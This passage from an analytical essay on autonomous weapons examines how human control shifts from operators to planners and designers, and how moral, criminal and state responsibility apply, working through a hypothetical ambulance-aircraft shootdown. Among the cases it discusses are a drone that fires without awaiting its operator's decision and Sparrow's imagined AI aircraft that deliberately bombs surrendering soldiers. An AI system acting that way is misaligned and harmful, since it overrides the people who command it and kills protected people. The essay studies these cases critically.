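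A 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker judged that commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply to machines only in some respects. Hepworth and colleagues change this to an unqualified "yes" for intent and orders, and a "yes" within set bounds for initiative. They base the change mainly on the rescue story, which they wrote themselves and in which the vehicle understands the commander perfectly. A story can show that an idea is coherent, but only trials could show that a machine would correctly interpret a hurried verbal order under fire. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that the vehicle exists. They also list better communication as one of the main requirements for their proposal, which is awkward because they recommend the proposal for places where communication fails.

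### Looking beyond the last operator

Lena Trabucco, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that people ask the wrong question when they focus on the operator. In Trabucco's imagined case, a Reaper drone detects apparent enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deciding when time has nearly run out, and the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. Afterwards everyone asks whether the operator had meaningful control.

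Trabucco would also ask about the designers, and about the planner who allowed the drone to strike by itself in remote areas. The case strongly supports this. Somebody decided that the drone should treat silence as permission, and with the opposite setting, the operator's hesitation would have prevented the strike. The planner's restriction to remote areas, presumably meant to protect civilians, also helped create the deadline, because the drone had to fire before the vehicle left the permitted area.

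Trabucco distinguishes three stages at which people can exercise control: design, operational planning, and the engagement itself. Planning receives the least attention, although it is when people decide whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular place. Design can influence the operator as well as the weapon. Operators may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95 per cent probability that the target is hostile than to one that shows a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, though the two figures mean the same thing.

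Trabucco does not argue that control belongs at the planning stage, or that the three stages together always provide enough control. That caution is sensible. Designers may leave a weapon's limits wide because they expect planners to narrow them, and planners may leave them wide because an operator will be watching. The operator may trust the weapon because others have tested and approved it. Each decision can be reasonable on its own and still contribute to an attack that nobody properly considered.

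Trabucco also goes too far in thinking that requiring a person to authorise each engagement defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. In the Reaper case, the software would have found the vehicle, identified it and predicted its route even if it had needed approval to fire, and those functions provide most of the benefit. Only the final second or two was at stake, and the operator's doubts were justified.

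Bode raises a different problem for the argument that control moves up. In Bode's account, people and machines share *agency*, the capacity to make choices and act, and how much each has depends on how they work together in a particular situation. The balance ranges from people doing most of the deciding to the machine's output determining nearly everything. A human in the loop may be "ornamental", appearing to have control without affecting the decision.

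Software can influence decisions at headquarters as well as at the console. Suppose software analyses past raids and recommends one sector for automatic fire, and a commander signs an order restricting automatic fire to that sector. If nobody had the time or the data to question the recommendation, the software has influenced both the limit and the engagements within it. The fourth premise depends on the people who set limits being outside the automated system, and fewer of them are as headquarters come to rely on programs like Maven.

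Bode also criticises the common idea that an armed force can give machines the tasks they do best and leave the rest to people, because handing over a task changes the work that remains. Hawley found the same with Patriot, whose crews lost the practice they needed to catch its mistakes. Staff officers who let software draw up every set of limits could lose the ability to notice a bad one.

This description is convincing but harder to use as a standard. If people and machines share agency in nearly every decision, a commander cannot tell from the concept alone how much sharing is too much. Bode suggests that militaries map where their own practices lie on the spectrum, then decide which tasks can tolerate more machine influence. Data processing might, for instance, while nominating targets might not. Douer and Meyer's measure could help with the mapping where staff make the same kind of decision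 many times, but it would show little about a decision taken once, such as whether to allow autonomous weapons into a city.

### Moving up or disappearing

When an operator can no longer affect an engagement, control may have moved to someone else or disappeared. The operator's position is the same in both cases, so an observer has to look further up the chain of command to tell which has happened. Trabucco says in passing that human control is meaningful only if it affects how the system behaves. Control has therefore moved up if someone at a higher level made a choice that affected the outcome, knew roughly what difference it would make, and could have chosen otherwise.

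At the air base with a drone defence that fires automatically in one sector, control has moved up if the commander chose the sector after studying civilian and military traffic, and changes it when the traffic changes. If the staff left the supplier's original setting in place because nobody thought about it, the formal chain of command is the same, but no one in it controls which harmless aircraft are at risk. An inspector could often tell which of these happened by checking the records for who last changed the limits and what information they had. If the limits have stayed the same for a year while the front has moved 50 km, probably nobody is using them to exercise control.

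The July attack in Zaporizhzhia is a mixed case. The Russian operators chose the type of target and the place. They could foresee that an explosion at a petrol station in a city might kill people nearby, so they still had some control over that risk, though they used it badly. But nobody chose the building that the drone hit or could steer the drone away from it. A better route planned beforehand, or a pilot with a working link, might have kept it away.

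The Ukrainian test raises a different question because the drones were set to attack anything in the area. They resembled an artillery barrage, which also kills whoever is there. If staff knew that only Russian soldiers were in the area, they controlled the most important part of the attack, who could be hit, before launch. But they gave up the chance to stop the attack when a soldier surrendered or lay wounded. Gunners firing from several kilometres away often lack that chance too, but their shells, unlike the drones, do not seek out survivors.

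In some engagements there is no good reason to move control up the chain of command. When a single crewed aircraft is still minutes away, the defence system's operators could learn more about it in that time, but a decision fixed by a setting from the night before would not take that information into account.

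## Who is responsible when an automated engagement goes wrong

A headquarters can determine the result of an automatic engagement hours beforehand and still escape blame for it. "Responsible" has several meanings. People *cause* an outcome if it would not have happened without them, even if they did nothing wrong. They are *to blame* if they acted badly and could have been expected to do better. They are *criminally liable* if a prosecutor can prove a defined offence, including the state of mind it requires. A state is *responsible in law* if its officials broke one of its international obligations, and it must then compensate the victims.

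Moral and legal responsibility do not always coincide. The captain of the Vincennes caused the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, but nobody stood trial. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that using AI for value judgements could create a gap between legal and moral responsibility, but there was also such a gap in 1988, when a person gave the order to fire.

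### How blame collects at the console

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it. Elish developed the idea from civilian accidents, in which early news coverage focused more on whoever had acted last than on faults in design and management.

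Military cases show signs of the same pattern. An Iranian general pointed to one of his own men after the loss of Flight 752, and the Gettysburg's investigators blamed the captain most, despite the earlier failures. But the captain was a senior officer with real authority to hold fire, and an officer near the end of the chain can deserve blame even if others do too.

One way to assign responsibility is to ask what other competent operators would have done with the same screen and the same number of seconds. If most would have stopped the shot, the operator is probably at fault. If hardly any would have, the fault more likely lies with whoever designed the job. A supervisor with four seconds to veto a shot may prevent very few mistakes and still be blamed for the rest.

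### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow worried about the opposite result, in which nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they are not reasons that could justify the killing. The argument then runs as follows:

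1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Without this, an army treats its enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of the system's limits. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices they could not predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the machine chose the target itself and the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
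4. The machine cannot be responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing someone for an act they did not control.

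The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose users take the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A Phalanx gun that fires on a friendly aircraft has no reasons of its own, so the person who switched it to automatic may still be to blame. Sparrow's concern extends to some systems with a human in the loop, because a pilot may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. People who review targets proposed by software are in a similar position.

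### Responsibility for taking the risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that someone who gives a weapon to a child, or to a machine that is not competent to use it, is responsible for what follows. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and hardly anyone doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed.

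Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, in which people may be responsible but not blameworthy. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have cost too much. Similarly, an air defence might meet a sensible standard of reliability and still fail in conditions that nobody could reasonably have prepared for. But unlike drivers, who benefit from the bridge, civilians under an enemy's air defence bear much of its risk and have no say in the standard. Simpson and Müller therefore treat the fair distribution of risk as the main moral test.

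In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies to Sparrow's point about control. On Himmelreich's definition, commanders control an outcome if it would reliably occur with a certain order from them and would not occur without it. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone controls whether a particular group of soldiers faces a risk of being bombed, because the risk exists only if the drone flies, but does not control whether the drone bombs them. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk can partly justify holding the commander responsible.

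Himmelreich's argument is the best answer to Sparrow for the weapons that armies have now. Under it, the commander is responsible for deciding to take a risk, not for the machine's choice. But the argument works only if the commander had a real choice not to use the weapon, and a captain facing a missile may not have had one. Himmelreich also leaves aside what the commander knew. If the manufacturer reported one error in 10,000 shots and the true figure was one in 100, the commander took a much larger risk than they had agreed to, and much of the blame moves to the manufacturer.

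Wood (2024) thinks some human will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy in almost all cases. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 book chapter, likewise attributes any gap in responsibility to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Both are persuasive about deployment but less helpful where ten people each made a small mistake, because the difficulty then is dividing the blame.

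In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a simpler remedy, in which a high-ranking person could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. This would give a senior officer a strong reason to ask hard questions before signing, and it would guarantee that someone answers to the victims' families. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and a criminal court could not convict on that basis.

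### What a court would have to prove against a commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines the relevant war crimes. They include intentionally attacking civilians or medical transport that carries the protective emblems, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court, but it can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory.

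Commanders are *directly* liable for war crimes that they commit or order, and automation makes little difference. A commander who sets a missile battery to fire at ambulance aircraft has committed a war crime with the battery, much as they might with a rifle. If they tell a subordinate to enter the setting, they have ordered a war crime.

It is much harder to convict someone who was only careless. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have meant to cause the result or have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it might occur is not enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks a court is unlikely to try a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

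This standard can favour senior people. The air-base defence in the earlier example made 12 wrong engagements a month when it fired automatically in every direction. Suppose one in 100 of these hits an aircraft with people aboard. The chance of at least one such hit is 0.4 per cent in a night, 11 per cent in a month and 94 per cent in two years. An officer who authorises automatic fire for one night can honestly expect no deaths. A minister who keeps the arrangement for two years should expect some deaths, but has not directed an attack at any particular aircraft. The minister is therefore harder to prosecute than the officer, despite knowing more about the total harm.

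*Command responsibility* is a separate form of liability, for failing to deal with crimes by subordinates. Article 28 sets these conditions for a military commander:

- The commander had effective command and control over the forces concerned.
- Those forces committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
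- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. Lawyers disagree about whether the prosecution must prove that better control would have prevented it.

The second condition requires a crime by a subordinate, so a commander who never checked a weapon's settings may not be liable, even though "should have known" seems to fit. An automatic gun cannot commit a crime because it cannot intend anything, and a staff officer who types the wrong coordinates has not intended to attack civilians. If no subordinate committed a crime, there is none that the commander failed to prevent. Hepworth and colleagues hoped that machines would fit into the existing system in which commanders answer for subordinates. The comparison works for military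 discipline but not for criminal responsibility for war crimes.

Knowing what a weapon can do may not satisfy the third condition either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a fast system may give the commander no warning to act on before the harm occurs. Distance can also help a commander's defence in court. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a remote commander.

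Article 28 still applies when people use an automated weapon to commit crimes. If operators deliberately send self-steering drones against ambulances, and their commander learns of it and does nothing, the commander can be held responsible under the article.

### Making careless settings a crime

A prosecutor would first need an offence that does not require intent. Suppose an officer sets a fire zone that covers a hospital's landing site. If the officer mistyped a number, that is negligence. If the software warned about the hospital and the officer knowingly took the risk, that is recklessness. If the officer wanted to hit the hospital's aircraft, that is intent, which existing law covers.

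International law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. The wording of the Rome Statute is stricter. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) adds that states have not agreed on an international definition of a crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not an international crime in itself.

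States could amend the Rome Statute to make it a war crime to activate an autonomous weapon with reckless disregard for the danger to civilians. The amendment would bind only the member states that accepted it. National parliaments could pass similar laws sooner, and many armed forces can already punish negligence under military law.

Either kind of law would also have to specify who must check what. A court cannot easily find that someone ignored a duty that the armed force never assigned. In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) want states to draw up a scheme showing where each person's role begins and ends. The scheme would help crews before an attack and prosecutors afterwards.

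Recklessness is a reasonable threshold for criminal liability. Prosecuting every typing error would give staff a reason to hide mistakes that colleagues could still correct. It would also tend to punish the junior officer at the keyboard rather than the superior who left one tired person to do the work alone. A law against recklessness could apply to that superior if they knew of the danger and accepted it.

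### The state's duty to answer and compensate

A state is responsible for an act or omission that breaks an international obligation and is legally attributable to it, even if no individual is convicted. Armed forces are organs of the state, so the state is responsible for what their members do, whether a person or a machine carried out the final step. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, even if it complicates the case against individuals. Governments have accepted the general rule in a UN expert group, which affirmed that wrongful acts involving lethal autonomous weapons engage a state's international responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*.

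A state may still dispute that it broke a rule. Bo and colleagues explain that the general law of state responsibility does not require fault, but particular obligations may. For example, lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the duty of distinction if it hits civilians by mistake. The duty to take feasible precautions is often easier to apply, because a claimant can point to a specific check that the armed force could have made but did not.

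Victims with a good case may still get nothing. Governments normally bring these claims against each other, and the International Court of Justice can hear them only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The families of Flight 655's victims waited almost eight years for a settlement.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes a law of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, often not a crime, for which the person who caused the harm must pay. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes the proposal as a way to hold the state, rather than an individual, responsible for attacks by weapons that cannot form criminal intent. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to all civilian harm in war, so states would pay even for lawful attacks. Similarly, a company that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it was careful.

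The proposal would spare families from having to prove what an officer was thinking, and it would make unreliable weapons more expensive to use. But a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and victims would still have to show whose weapon hit them. The greatest obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm they can now lawfully cause without compensating anyone.

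### An ambulance aircraft in the wrong zone

Suppose a relief organisation wants to fly wounded civilians out of a war zone at night. Its aircraft carries the red cross, and both sides have agreed to the route. An air-defence commander authorises automatic fire against drones from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., in a zone that ends 3 km west of that route.

A staff officer entering the zone into the system types 36.4 degrees of longitude for the eastern boundary instead of 36.3. At a latitude of 48 degrees, this moves the boundary about 7.4 km east, so the zone now covers the route. The ambulance aircraft flies low and slowly and has no military transponder. The system labels it a drone and gives the supervisor six seconds to stop the shot. The supervisor does not stop it, and all five people aboard die.

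*The commander* helped cause the deaths by authorising automatic fire, but the zone in the order was safe. The commander is partly to blame if nobody was required to check the zone in the system against the one in the order, since an eventual typing error is easy to foresee. There is no good case for direct criminal liability, because the commander neither meant to hit the aircraft nor knew that it would be hit. Command responsibility does not apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime.

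*The staff officer* made the mistake that put the aircraft inside the zone. How much blame the officer deserves depends on the conditions. A slip after 14 hours on duty, in software that accepts any number, is more forgivable than one by a rested officer who skipped a required check. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the accused lacked the necessary intent or knowledge because of it. The officer believed the boundary was correct, so this exclusion applies.

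*The supervisor* saw a track labelled as a drone in an area where the system had permission to fire. After the time needed to notice the alert and press the button, about four seconds were left to discover that both the label and the boundary were wrong. The supervisor had nothing to check them against unless the screen showed the ambulance route. Almost anyone in that position would have let the system fire, and by Douer and Meyer's measure the supervisor's contribution to the outcome would be close to zero. Although a hurried press statement could truthfully say that the supervisor "failed to intervene", the supervisor deserves little or no blame.

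A few different facts could turn the case into a criminal one:

| Person | Fact that would point to a war crime |
|---|---|
| Commander | An aide said before the flight that the zone covered the ambulance route, and the commander left automatic fire on |
| Staff officer | The officer extended the zone on purpose to hit the aircraft; knowingly dismissing a warning might be enough if the court accepted recklessness |
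| Supervisor | The supervisor recognised the ambulance aircraft in time and chose to let the system fire |

For the supervisor in the table, Boulanin and Bo consider it an open question whether failing to suspend an attack that one expects to harm civilians amounts to deliberately attacking them. Even if it does, a prosecutor would have to prove what the supervisor had realised in the six seconds available.

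*The state* has the weakest defence. The commander, the staff officer and the supervisor all belong to its armed forces, so their conduct counts as its own. It had agreed to the ambulance route, and a second officer could have compared the route with the zone in five minutes. The families therefore have a strong case that the state failed to take feasible precautions and owes them compensation. The state could reply that the mistake was honest, but that is a better defence against a charge of intent than against one of inadequate checks. Under a law of war torts, the families would not need to prove that the checks were inadequate.

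The company that built the system may also deserve some blame if its software let a fire zone overlap a protected route without a warning. If the armed force knew of the defect when it bought the system, it deserves more of the blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to make technology companies liable and complains that the UN group's September text assigns them no responsibility.

### The records an investigator would need

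Most of these conclusions depend on facts that people may remember wrongly or have reason to hide. An investigator could establish many of them from records that the system and the headquarters kept automatically:

| Record | What it could establish in the ambulance case |
|---|---|
| Settings, including earlier versions and the name of whoever changed them | The boundary was wrong, and who entered it and when |
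| The signed authorisation and its map | Where the commander meant the zone to end |
| Messages and warnings, with proof of receipt | Who knew about the flight, and whether anyone reported the overlap |
| Sensor and engagement logs | What the radar measured, why the software chose "drone" and when it fired |
| A recording of the supervisor's display | Whether the ambulance route was visible and how long the alert lasted |
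| Voice recordings, duty rosters and training records | What the crew said, how tired they were and what they had practised |
| The exact software version and its test results | Whether the designers or buyers already knew of the fault |

The display recording matters most in judging the supervisor's responsibility. An engagement log might show that the system had stored the ambulance route, but not whether it appeared on the supervisor's screen. Without the recording, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the supervisor had ignored the route.

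The display's clock and the weapon's clock must also agree. If the display's runs four seconds behind, the records cannot show whether the supervisor had six seconds to react or two. The inquiry into Flight 655 depended on such data because the Aegis recordings contradicted what the crew remembered.

Devitt suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could condense long uneventful periods and highlight changes, such as the loss of a sensor. This would help a commander follow a mission that lasts for weeks. An investigator would still need the full record, because the summary might omit an important event that the software failed to recognise.

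A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, and a jammed one cannot transmit a copy. The force that launched it should therefore keep the settings, the software and the mission orders. These records would show what people chose before launch, but not what the drone's sensors detected at the end.

Machine learning creates another difficulty, because even a system's designers may not be able to explain why it recognised an object as a target. Boulanin and Bo suggest that a ban on unacceptable weapons could include those whose algorithms make it impossible to trace the cause of an accident. Such a ban should depend on what investigators can trace. In the ambulance case, they could find the wrong boundary without understanding the recognition software. To investigate the false "drone" label, they could replay the recorded radar data through the same version of the software and vary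 the height or speed until the label changed. This could show whether the designers should have found the fault in testing, even though it would not fully explain the software.

Somebody outside the unit must also be able to get the records. An armed force that investigates itself can hold back the results, as the Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab shows. Commanders have good reasons to keep radar data and rules of engagement secret, but a state could show them to a judge or an independent inspector with a security clearance. The system should automatically copy its logs to a place where the unit cannot alter them, because those with the most to lose from an investigation may otherwise handle the evidence first.
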